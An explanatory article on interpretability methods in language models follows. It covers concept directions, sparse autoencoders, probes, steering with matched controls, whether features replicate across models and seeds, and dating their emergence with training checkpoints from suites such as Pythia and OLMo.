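# Replicating interpretability findings across language models and dating when features appear in training

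## Features, directions and training checkpoints

Interpretability is the study of which properties of the input a trained neural network represents, where it represents them, and how they shape the output. Language models take in text and predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Inside them, researchers have found signals for the sentiment of a review, the truth of a statement, the latitude of a city and the tendency to flatter. They usually find such a signal in one model after its training has ended, which leaves open whether the finding holds in other models and when during training the signal arose.

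### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector for each token the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes an output, and adds it back to the stream. That output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix, called the readout or unembedding, turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary.

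A model's activations at a given layer and token are the numbers in the stream there. They form a vector of 4,096 entries in Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and 3,584 entries in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 (Raj, 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*). Even models of equal width do not share coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it would give a model with the same behavior but different activations. Entry 17 in one model therefore has no special relation to entry 17 in another, so models have to be compared by something other than the position of entries.

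A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space. The further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A direction tied to a named concept, such as sycophancy or positive mood, is called a concept direction or concept axis. The assumption that features are directions, known as the linear representation hypothesis, does not always hold. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists exceptions, including transformers that represent the days of the week as points around a circle.

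### Two ways to find a direction

The difference of means needs labeled examples. A researcher collects texts that have some property and texts that lack it, runs the model on both sets, records the activations h at one layer and one token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the difference of means on simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in. They preferred it to logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, for a geometric reason. If a second feature also varies in the data and its direction is not at right angles to the one sought, logistic regression tilts its boundary to avoid the interference, and the direction it returns no longer matches the concept's direction. In their tests on the LLaMA-2 models, the difference of means classified statements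 about as well as the alternatives and had more causal influence on the output.

Its weakness is that it picks up any difference between the two sets of texts, including unintended ones. For statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the statement, but at −0.63 when the same statements are negated. A direction found from the plain statements alone could be tracking probability instead of truth, which is why Marks and Tegmark also used negated statements.

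A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It starts from a difficulty with single neurons, many of which respond to a jumble of things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition: a network may pack in more features than it has dimensions by giving each its own direction and relying on only a few being active at once. An SAE tries to undo the packing. With x for an activation taken from the model, its parts are:

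- encoder: z = f(Ex + b)
- decoder: x̂ = Dz + c
- loss: the average over many x of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The vector z holds the feature activations and is much longer than x. The function f is commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one learned direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions whose entries in z are not zero, plus a constant c. The first term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction. The second adds up the absolute values of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features, 32 times the width of the activations, for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

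A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces unnamed features in no particular order, so feature 500 in one SAE does not correspond to feature 500 in another. Crosscoders, which are SAEs fitted jointly to several models or checkpoints, avoid this problem by using one shared feature index for all of them.

It is unclear how far SAE features can be trusted. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, although they explained 71% of the variance. On real activations, SAEs with some parts frozen at or near random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing). In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025)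 fitted SAEs to models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and in many settings the scores were similar to those from trained models. So good SAE scores in two models are no evidence that both learned the same features, or that the SAEs found anything the models had learned.

### Probes, steering and matched controls

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). To steer a model, a researcher adds a vector to its activations while it runs and measures the change in output. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes the vector from a single pair of opposed prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. Contrastive activation addition, the method of *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*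 (2023), averages over many pairs, so its vector is a difference of means.

Suppose a toy model has a two-dimensional residual stream. Two cheerful reviews give the activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two gloomy ones give (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and subtracting the gloomy average from the cheerful one gives the concept direction, (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8).

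Suppose a new review has the activation (3, 2). Its position along the direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. The cheerful reviews average 6.4 and the gloomy ones 1.4, so the probe classifies the new review as gloomy because 3.4 is below the midpoint of 3.9. Steering adds two units of the direction, (1.2, 1.6), which moves the activation to (4.2, 3.6). Suppose the readout's score for "good" minus its score for "bad" equals the sum of the two coordinates minus 6. This difference is −1 before steering and +1.8 afterwards, so the output changes from "bad" to "good".

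Perhaps any vector of that length would have flipped the output. A matched control checks this by repeating the test with a random vector of the same length. Adding (1.6, −1.2) raises the gap only to −0.6, so the output stays "bad", but adding (0, 2) raises it to +1 and flips the output. In this toy example, about 38% of all vectors of length 2 would flip the output, so one success with the concept direction is weak evidence that the direction matters, and so is one control that fails to flip it.

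In a real model with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically around 1/64 in magnitude, so steering along a random direction hardly changes the gap between any two given readout scores. A random direction is therefore an easy control to beat. *SteerCheck* (2026) adds two stricter controls. One uses directions drawn from the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most. The other uses directions built from the real contrast pairs, with the sign of each pair's difference flipped at random.

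Whether a steering effect appears specific to a task can depend on the choice of control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a steering vector for a word task with four other vectors of equal length, in one Llama and one Qwen model. In Llama, the task's own vector had a normalized effect of 0.824, and none of the others exceeded 0.085. In Qwen, it reached 0.544 and a random direction 0.175, but three non-random comparison vectors scored between 0.612 and 0.665. With only a random control, the effect in Qwen would have looked specific to the task, and testing only Llama would not have revealed that this specificity fails in another model.

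A direction that has a stronger effect than its controls may still not steer the behavior it is named after. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from multiple-choice questions in which A, B and C stood for taboo, normal and expected behavior, and then reassigned the letters. After subtracting the effect of random directions of equal length, they found that under one reassignment, steering shifted the scores by 3.07 toward the old letter and by 0.97 away from the intended meaning.

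Probes need controls as well. In the toy example, a straight line can separate 14 of the 16 ways to label the four reviews, so a perfect fit there proves nothing. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label and trained probes on those labels too. With popular settings, a small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. They called the difference, here 4.5 points, selectivity. Linear probes had relatively high selectivity.

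A failed probe is also hard to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network. Sometimes the researcher has probed for the wrong property. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes for black against white pieces reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%.

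### Checkpoints

Training adjusts a model's weights over many thousands of steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one of those steps. The final checkpoint can show that a feature exists, but not when it appeared. By running the same measurement on a series of checkpoints, a researcher can find the two between which the feature appeared.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked when a simple component appears in training, namely attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. He used four sizes of Pythia, a suite of open models released with their training checkpoints, and nine random seeds of each size. A seed sets a run's starting weights and, in some suites, the order of its data. The heads tended to emerge around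 step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion of some 300 billion tokens, and the timing was very similar across seeds.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely a change can be dated. Trott's series is dense up to step 1,000 but has nothing between steps 50,000 and 100,000, so a change at step 70,000 would have shown up only as a difference between two checkpoints roughly 100 billion tokens apart. Early coverage may also matter most for concept directions. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy kept shifting throughout pretraining (the long first phase on general text), but most of the change came early.

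### Universality

The expectation that separate networks learn the same features goes back to work on images. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and ended within 0.2 percentage points of one another in accuracy. For each unit in one network, they looked for the unit in another whose activity correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, these correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so some features appeared reliably across networks while others appeared in only one. They also found groups of units that spanned the same small subspace in different networks even though the individual units differed, which is an early reason to compare directions rather than neurons.

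Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, named the idea universality and credited the earlier term. They claimed that analogous features, and analogous circuits of features connected by weights, form across models and tasks. They had seen curve detectors in four image networks of different designs, but called their evidence anecdotal. They also noted that correlation could mislead, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would correlate highly and still be different features. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, asked whether findings in one language model transfer to others that differ in training, size, architecture or language.

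Much research depends on whether findings from one model hold in others. Lee and colleagues tabulate twelve studies that found linear representations. Five used a single model, and none lists more than four. Developers replace their models within months, and research lags behind. Raj's paper, from November 2026, tests Llama 2, released in 2023, and Qwen2.5, from 2024. Lee and colleagues note that physicists don't have to worry about the universe changing while they gather evidence. Olah and colleagues thought that if universality turned out to be mostly false, researchers would have to settle for studying a few socially important models and hope that those stopped changing. Trott raises a more basic problem, which is that nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be, so someone who finds a circuit in GPT-2 has no agreed grounds for saying which other models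 should have it.

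## Stating what is supposed to be the same in two models

The claim "Pythia-410M has a direction for sycophancy" is about one set of weights, so no result from another model could contradict it. To make the claim replicable, a researcher has to say which other models should have the direction and what would count as finding it, such as the accuracy a probe must reach on new examples or the margin by which steering must beat its matched controls. Ideally, the researcher sets these criteria before testing the second model, because the choice of measure can decide whether two models count as the same.

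### Steps of distance

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, starting parameters and training data. Changing one or more of these produces models that can be roughly ordered by how far they are from the model in which a finding was first made.

| Step | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, run again | Hardware, software, numerical precision | One Pythia-410M checkpoint on two machines |
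| New seed | Starting weights and, in some suites, data order | Two training runs of Pythia-410M |
| New size | Number and width of layers | Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B |
| New training data | The text | Pythia's design trained on two text collections, the Pile and OpenWebText |
| New family | Data, tokenizer, recipe and details of design, all at once | Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, an open model from another developer |
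| New architecture | How the network combines information from different tokens | Pythia and Mamba, a recurrent design |

Even the same model can behave differently when run again. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies change commercial models without renaming them. In 2023, scores on a test of recognizing prime numbers differed by as much as 60% between versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 released three months apart, and neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available. Downloaded weights stay fixed, but hardware, software and reduced precision can still alter the output. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) had to run the early checkpoints of Pythia 1B in 32-bit arithmetic because some attention values were too small for 16-bit numbers, which made the ratios computed from them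 undefined.

For a new seed, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how often attention heads recur. They trained 26 designs of small GPT-style transformers, 50 times each for those with two to eight layers and five times each for those with twelve. For every head i in one run, they searched the same layer of each other run n for the head j with the most similar attention pattern:

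S(i) = meanₙ maxⱼ meanₚ cos(Aᵢ(p), Aₙⱼ(p))

Here Aᵢ(p) is the attention that head i gives from each token of prompt p to each other token, written as one vector, and Aₙⱼ(p) is the same for head j in run n. In one eight-layer design, S averaged about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5. The 0.70 does not mean that 70% of layer 5's heads recurred. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have a positive cosine, and picking the best match out of eight raises it further.

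Replacing the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which shrinks weights differently, made heads in the deeper models more stable and left their prediction quality nearly unchanged. The residual stream was more stable than the heads throughout. This is encouraging for claims about concept directions, but the index Bali and colleagues used for the stream compares whole sets of activations and could miss the loss of a single direction.

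Moving to a new architecture may be a smaller step than moving to a new model family, which would also change the data and tokenizer. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained Pythia, Mamba and RWKV (a recurrent design, like Mamba) on the same text in the same order with the same tokenizer, using six seeds for each. From step 80 onward, the log probabilities the models assigned to words in context correlated at 0.93 or more across both architectures and seeds.

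But this result is about outputs, and correlation is a weak test of whether outputs match. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) notes that two models can correlate almost perfectly even if one is far more confident than the other.

### Five kinds of correspondence

Naming the models does not specify what they should have in common. The order of heads within a layer is as arbitrary as the coordinates of activation space, so a head's number does not identify the corresponding head in another model. Trott borrows a solution from neurophysiology, where circuits also vary between individuals and researchers match cells by gene expression, function, timing and connections. He proposes five ways components of two models can correspond. The sentences in the table apply them to previous-token heads, with thresholds chosen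 for illustration.

| Correspondence | What has to match | A sentence that a new model could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Some head gives at least half of its attention, on average, to the preceding token. |
| Positional | Its layer, or its relative depth | The strongest such head is in the middle third of the layers. |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | Its score first passes one half between 1 and 4 billion tokens. |
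| Relational | How it interacts with other components | Removing it weakens an induction head in a later layer. |
| Configurational | Its region of weight or activation space | Once the two models' spaces are aligned, its weights are closer to the original head's than those of any other head in its layer. |

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B and then A again, the head attends to B and raises the predicted probability that B comes next. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer to do this. Trott considers induction heads the most promising candidates for generalization because earlier studies had found them in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and similar points in training, and always together with previous-token heads.

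Trott considers only the functional match strictly necessary. Different systems can do the same job in different ways, as in evolution, but each further match strengthens the case that two components are the same. The same scheme applies to concept directions. For example, a functional and positional claim about sycophancy might be that in at least eight of nine seeds of Pythia-410M, a difference-of-means direction from the middle third of the layers separates new sycophantic replies from honest ones with 90% accuracy, and steering along it changes the rate of sycophantic replies more than steering along 95 of 100 random directions of equal length does. The claim would be false if two seeds lacked such a direction.

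### Previous-token heads in 36 training runs

With his study of previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads, Trott tested developmental and positional correspondence. The 36 runs were nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. The score of head h on a sentence of n tokens is

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2 to n

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head gives from token i to the token before it. If a head gives shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 in a four-token sentence, its score is 0.7. The score needs a baseline, because a head that spread its attention evenly over the current and all earlier tokens would still get about 0.14 on a sentence of 20 tokens. Trott averaged the scores over sentences from ten English stories and followed the highest-scoring head in each run through 16 checkpoints.

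A single curve fitted to all 36 runs, with the logarithm of the training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variance. It puts the onset between steps 512 and 2,000. Pythia has only one checkpoint inside that window, at step 1,000, which is too few to date the onset more closely. The curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between different sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear, because any two curves that stay low and then rise once at about the same step will correlate strongly.

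Size still made a difference, as the larger models had an earlier onset, a steeper rise and a higher peak. Trott defined onset as the first checkpoint at which the score rose fast enough relative to the logarithm of the step, and averaged the result over many thresholds so that it would not depend on a single cutoff. The window has few checkpoints, and the difference in onset is harder to see than the differences in slope and peak, so a denser series would be most useful for testing onset.

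Position was much less consistent. In Pythia-14M the strongest head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and across model sizes the heads tended only weakly toward the middle layers. Trott concludes that these heads appear at consistent points in training but not at consistent positions in the network. He did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the evidence that they have the same function in different models is limited to their attention patterns.

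Models that develop the same feature at the same time may also still make different predictions. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the predictions of five seeds of each of five Pythia sizes using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The seeds' predictions grew more alike up to step 256, as all the seeds learned how common each word is. They then moved sharply apart between steps 256 and 2,000, when Trott's heads form, apparently because each seed began to use context differently. The larger models' predictions slowly converged again afterwards, but those of the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had begun.

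### Same timing, different layer

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) found the same split between timing and position for a more meaningful task, interpreting ambiguous words. For example, "lamb" is meat after "marinated" and an animal after "friendly". Rivière and Trott took 504 pairs of sentences, each pair sharing an ambiguous noun, and measured the distance between a model's two vectors for that noun. They then tested how well these distances predicted human ratings of how related the two meanings were. They also recorded how strongly each head attended from the noun to the word that settles its meaning.

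In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, the fit to human ratings jumped at similar checkpoints, and attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Someone who found this head in layer 3 of one seed and checked only layer 3 in the others would have reported a failed replication in about half of them, even though those seeds have the same kind of head in layer 4.

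Matching heads by function also requires care. In the main release of Pythia-14M, heads 1 and 2 of layer 3 both attended strongly to the disambiguating word, which in the original sentences always came directly before the noun. Rivière and Trott then inserted a filler, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 1 still attended to "friendly", but head 2 now attended mainly to "of", as a previous-token head would. Neither generalized well to sentences in which a verb disambiguated the noun. Pythia-410M had several heads that passed both tests. Using only the original sentences, one would have put all of these heads in the same class.

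Whether the finding carries over from 14M to 410M depends on how it is stated. Both models have at least one head that attends to the disambiguating word, but the claim that the model depends on these particular heads holds in 14M and nearly fails in 410M. When Rivière and Trott disabled the attention of the two heads in 14M, the model lost about 21 percentage points more of its fit to human ratings than when they disabled control heads in the same layer. In 410M they disabled the six most promising heads, and the effect was about 30 times smaller and absent from the layer with the best fit. They suggest that other heads among the 384 in 410M perform overlapping functions.

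### Same algorithm, different heads

Components can also change within a single training run while the procedure they carry out stays the same. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. They defined a circuit as the smallest set of connected components that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance on a task when the rest of the model receives corrupted inputs.

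One of their four tasks was indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In Pythia, some heads detect that John's name has occurred twice, others pass this information on, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. The name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in models of different sizes. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the copying, and the model's performance on the task remained steady.

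To find out whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each stage ran through the expected type of head. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last stage, with no dramatic shift during training in any model from 160M to 2.8B. One smaller difference was that the circuit in Pythia-160M lacked a type of head that the larger models used. Another was that heads that suppress repeated words helped in Pythia but hurt performance in the circuit that earlier work had described in GPT-2. These results come from one model family and tasks simple enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

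Xu extended the comparison to other families with Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. At least three strong induction heads were present by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE, whose first published checkpoint is at 20 billion. Pythia was earliest by token count but latest by share of total training, at 2.1% compared with 0.8% for OLMo and 0.4% for OLMoE, so a claim about when a feature appears has to state its unit. The timing of previous-token heads varied more. Thirty had formed by 6 billion tokens in Pythia and by 20 billion in OLMoE, but not until 117 billion in OLMo. The heads that made up the induction circuits also changed during training. Of all the heads in the first or final circuit, only about a third were in both.

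*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) concludes that, among models of about 1 billion parameters, there is no single circuit for a given capability across families. A claim about the algorithm holds under more of these changes than a claim about particular heads does, but it is also easier to satisfy, so it needs numbers such as the shares that Tigges and colleagues computed.

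Whether two models count as the same can depend on the numerical criterion used. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), GPT-2 small and five other models with its architecture all solved indirect object identification with 98.9 to 99.8% accuracy. The five differed from one another only in seed. By one criterion, GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the five needed two, so the five agreed. When the threshold for a sufficient set of heads was 0.95, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three.

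How overlap is counted matters just as much. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares two versions of a transformer that predicts the next step of simple logical proofs, one with all its weights and one with 75% of them held at zero. The circuits found in the two versions shared most of their top ten heads when a fixed rule broke ties in the scores. The overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random, and for groups of connections it was sometimes close to chance.

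Two circuits with low overlap can still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits from five sizes of Pythia using one sample of inputs. The circuits varied in structure, but they performed about equally well on a different sample, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines a network's circuits, representations and interpretation separately, and gives a criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent.

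### Automated tools and missing checkpoints

Trott argues that researchers would need a vocabulary for saying how circuits resemble one another even if software could find the circuits of every new model, which might leave little need to predict them from old ones. Sheng and Fu's results support him. They had extracted circuits from both of their models, and how similar the circuits appeared still depended on the method of comparison.

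A more practical objection is that most developers publish neither extra seeds nor intermediate checkpoints. Trott thinks the situation is worse still, because existing models reflect commercial and research interests and are not a representative sample of possible models. But he thinks a question can be important even if it is hard to investigate, and he advises fitting the claim to the models available. Researchers can study timing across seeds in Pythia or OLMo 2. Questions about position or about relations between components need only the final weights.

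This works for small models but doesn't cover larger ones, because Pythia has extra seeds only up to 410M parameters. Suppose a direction found in a large Llama model is missing from a Qwen model of the same size. Without a second seed of either model, we can't tell whether the difference comes from the model family or would also appear between two runs of the same recipe. The models that Michaelov and colleagues trained to compare architectures help with part of the problem because they come with 1,314 checkpoints in total, including, to the researchers' knowledge, the first public ones for Mamba and RWKV. However, these models have at most 169 million parameters, and their training stopped after 4,000 steps.

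How much access researchers need to a model depends on the claim they want to make. In their paper on openness, Michaelov and colleagues argue that a closed model is enough to show that a behavior is possible, but never enough to support a claim about internal mechanisms. Open weights are sometimes enough for a claim about mechanisms, but showing that a mechanism comes from a particular kind of training text may also require the data or the training code.

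## Choosing models and checking their checkpoints

A study of training may need intermediate checkpoints, extra seeds and the training data in its original order, but few developers publish all three. Some published files also contain errors that would ruin such a study without producing an error message.

### Pythia

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia for this kind of study. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presented transformers in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI later added models of 14 and 31 million parameters at the request of interpretability researchers. It trained each of the original sizes twice, once on the Pile, a collection of English text from 22 sources, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. For each version of the Pile, it trained all sizes on the same text in the same order.

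Each training step updates the weights once, after the model has read one batch of text. The amounts are the same for every size:

- 1,024 sequences × 2,048 tokens = 2,097,152 tokens per step
- 143,000 steps × 2,097,152 tokens = 299,892,736,000 tokens in all

The standard Pile has 334 billion tokens, so the models trained on it finish before completing one pass. The deduplicated copy has 207 billion, so the models trained on that copy begin a second pass at about step 99,000. If a feature first appears in one of these deduplicated models after that step, the repeated text could be the cause. Biderman and colleagues suggest comparing checkpoints from shortly before and after the second pass begins.

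Each run has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 at every thousandth step. From step 1 to step 2,000, each checkpoint has been trained on about twice as much text as the one before it, so an event in this range can be dated only to within a factor of two. By step 50,000, neighboring checkpoints differ by only 2% in the amount of training text. The checkpoints are therefore furthest apart, in relative terms, during the period when Trott's previous-token heads form. In *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, teys7007 narrowed this gap by training a new run and saving a checkpoint every 50 steps through part of the early period.

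EleutherAI also provides a tool that recovers the exact batch from any training step. If a direction changes between steps 3,000 and 4,000, a researcher can search the 2.1 billion tokens the model was trained on in between. That search can only suggest a cause. To test one, Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% or 21% of some runs on text in which they had changed most pronouns to feminine ones. The models' scores on targeted measures of gender bias fell.

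The models differ in learning rate and depth as well as parameter count. The learning rate, which scales each update, falls from 0.001 in the 70M model to 0.00012 in the 12B model. Larger models don't always have more layers. The 410M model has 24 and the 1B model has 16, so layer 12 is halfway through the 410M model but three quarters of the way through the 1B model.

The parameter counts in the model names can also be misleading about scale, because they include the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores. Those matrices hold about 92% of the parameters in Pythia-14M. Without them, the 70M model is 16 times as large as the 14M model, rather than five times as the names imply. Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring model size without these matrices.

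### Extra seeds

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more runs at each of five sizes: 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M. All 45 use the standard Pile and the same checkpoint schedule, which gives about 7,000 new checkpoints. With the original run, which the study calls seed 0, each size has ten runs. (The seed of the original run was in fact 1234, the default of EleutherAI's training software, according to a copy of the suite's documentation on Ecosyste.ms.)

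A new seed changes both the starting weights and the batches, and either change could explain a difference between two runs. The batches change because the software shuffles documents before joining them into sequences of fixed length, so runs with different seeds train on much the same documents, cut and combined in different ways. EleutherAI's official collection, *PolyPythias*, includes six runs of Pythia-160M outside the main set that can separate the two causes. Three change only the data seed and three only the starting weights. Three runs of each kind at one size could reveal a large difference between the two causes, but not a small one. Pythia Paths, a website about the suite, concludes that the public seeds cannot separate the causes, but this is true only of the main set.

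The extra seeds give a baseline for how much disagreement to expect between models. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of seed 0 using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. So if Pythia-410M and a model from another family also have a kappa of about 0.5 on these questions, they disagree no more than two Pythia runs do.

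Two of the ten 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, are outliers. Their loss (the error in predicting the next token) jumped during training, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean. A researcher should decide before testing whether to include them. The earlier hypothetical claim that at least eight of nine seeds of Pythia-410M have a sycophancy direction would fail if only these two lacked one.

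*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) tests whether training favors some of a model's coordinates, even though they are arbitrary in principle. A single run can't answer this, so the study compares the residual streams of two models that differ only in seed, at 29 checkpoints and five sizes. It measures how much better the models' own coordinates match than randomly rotated ones do.

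The main limitation is model size. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills, excluded models below 410M because they performed poorly. For such skills, 410M is the only Pythia size with both extra seeds and adequate performance. Other multi-seed suites are of little help. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten public GPT-2 runs in two sizes, the larger with 355M parameters, and ten Llama-2-7B runs whose checkpoints remain unpublished.

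### Other suites

Researchers often use OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, to test whether a result from Pythia holds in larger and newer models. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows the readout matrix through training in three sizes of Pythia, then in OLMo 2 7B as a check on a different design. It used 32 checkpoints from each run. For Pythia, 20 of these came from before step 10,000, which is sensible when most of the change is expected early.

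OLMo's step labels can be ambiguous because training has several stages. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists OLMo 3 checkpoints up to step 1,413,814 in the first stage, with the count restarting in the second and third stages. Three different checkpoints are therefore called step 2,000. OLMo 3 also has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000 of the first stage. Those steps cover about 4 billion tokens, and previous-token heads emerge in Pythia after about 2 billion, so the checkpoints are too far apart to test whether these heads emerge equally early in OLMo 3.

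Four other suites extend the range of data and languages:

- LLM360, a project that publishes whole training runs, released two 7B models, Amber and Crystal. Amber learned mainly from natural language and Crystal from a mix with much more code.
- BLOOM, from an international collaboration, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss institutions, are multilingual.
- Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref 0.01*, trained models of four sizes on eight different datasets and released all the intermediate checkpoints.

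In 2026, OpenEuroLLM was publishing checkpoints of Prelude, an experimental 9B model, while still training it. The planned training data was 10 trillion tokens, about 80% of them English, code and mathematics. Researchers can predict a late change in a feature during such a run and publish the prediction before the checkpoint that would test it exists.

| Suite | Sizes | Training tokens | Checkpoints | Open data | Seeds |
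|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | 300 billion | 154 per run; every 2.1 billion tokens after the early ones | Yes, with its order | One run per size and data version |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M | 300 billion | As in Pythia | Yes, with its order | Nine extra per size |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | 4 to 6 trillion | About every 4 billion tokens at 7B | Yes | One main run per size |
| OLMo 3 | 7B and 32B | About 6 trillion | About every 4 billion tokens at 7B, in the first stage | Yes | One main run per size |
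| Apertus | 8B and 70B | 15 trillion | Intermediate checkpoints | Yes | One main run per size |
| BLOOM | 560M to 176B | About 350 billion | As few as eight per model | In part | One run per size |
| LLM360 (Amber, Crystal) | 7B | 1.3 and 1.4 trillion | Amber: 360, about 3.5 billion tokens apart | Yes | One run each |
| open-sci-ref | 0.13B to 1.7B | 50 billion to 1 trillion | All intermediate checkpoints | Yes | Varies the dataset instead |
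| Prelude | 9B | 10 trillion planned | Published during training | Mix documented | One run |

The best models to use depend on the claim being tested. Pythia is best for testing whether a feature appears at the same time in models of different sizes, and PolyPythias is best for testing whether a difference is larger than the difference between seeds. Open-sci-ref is better for studying the effect of training data than comparing Amber with Crystal, because those two also differ in design details. The cleanest comparison of architectures uses the small Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models that Michaelov and colleagues trained on identical text.

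Researchers can use OLMo 2 to check whether a direction exists before a model learns to act as an assistant, because its developers also released checkpoints from the later instruction training. This matters for traits such as sycophancy. Apertus and BLOOM are suitable for testing whether a direction is shared across languages, but BLOOM has only eight checkpoints, so researchers can only roughly estimate when a direction appears in it.

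### Cloned weights under different labels

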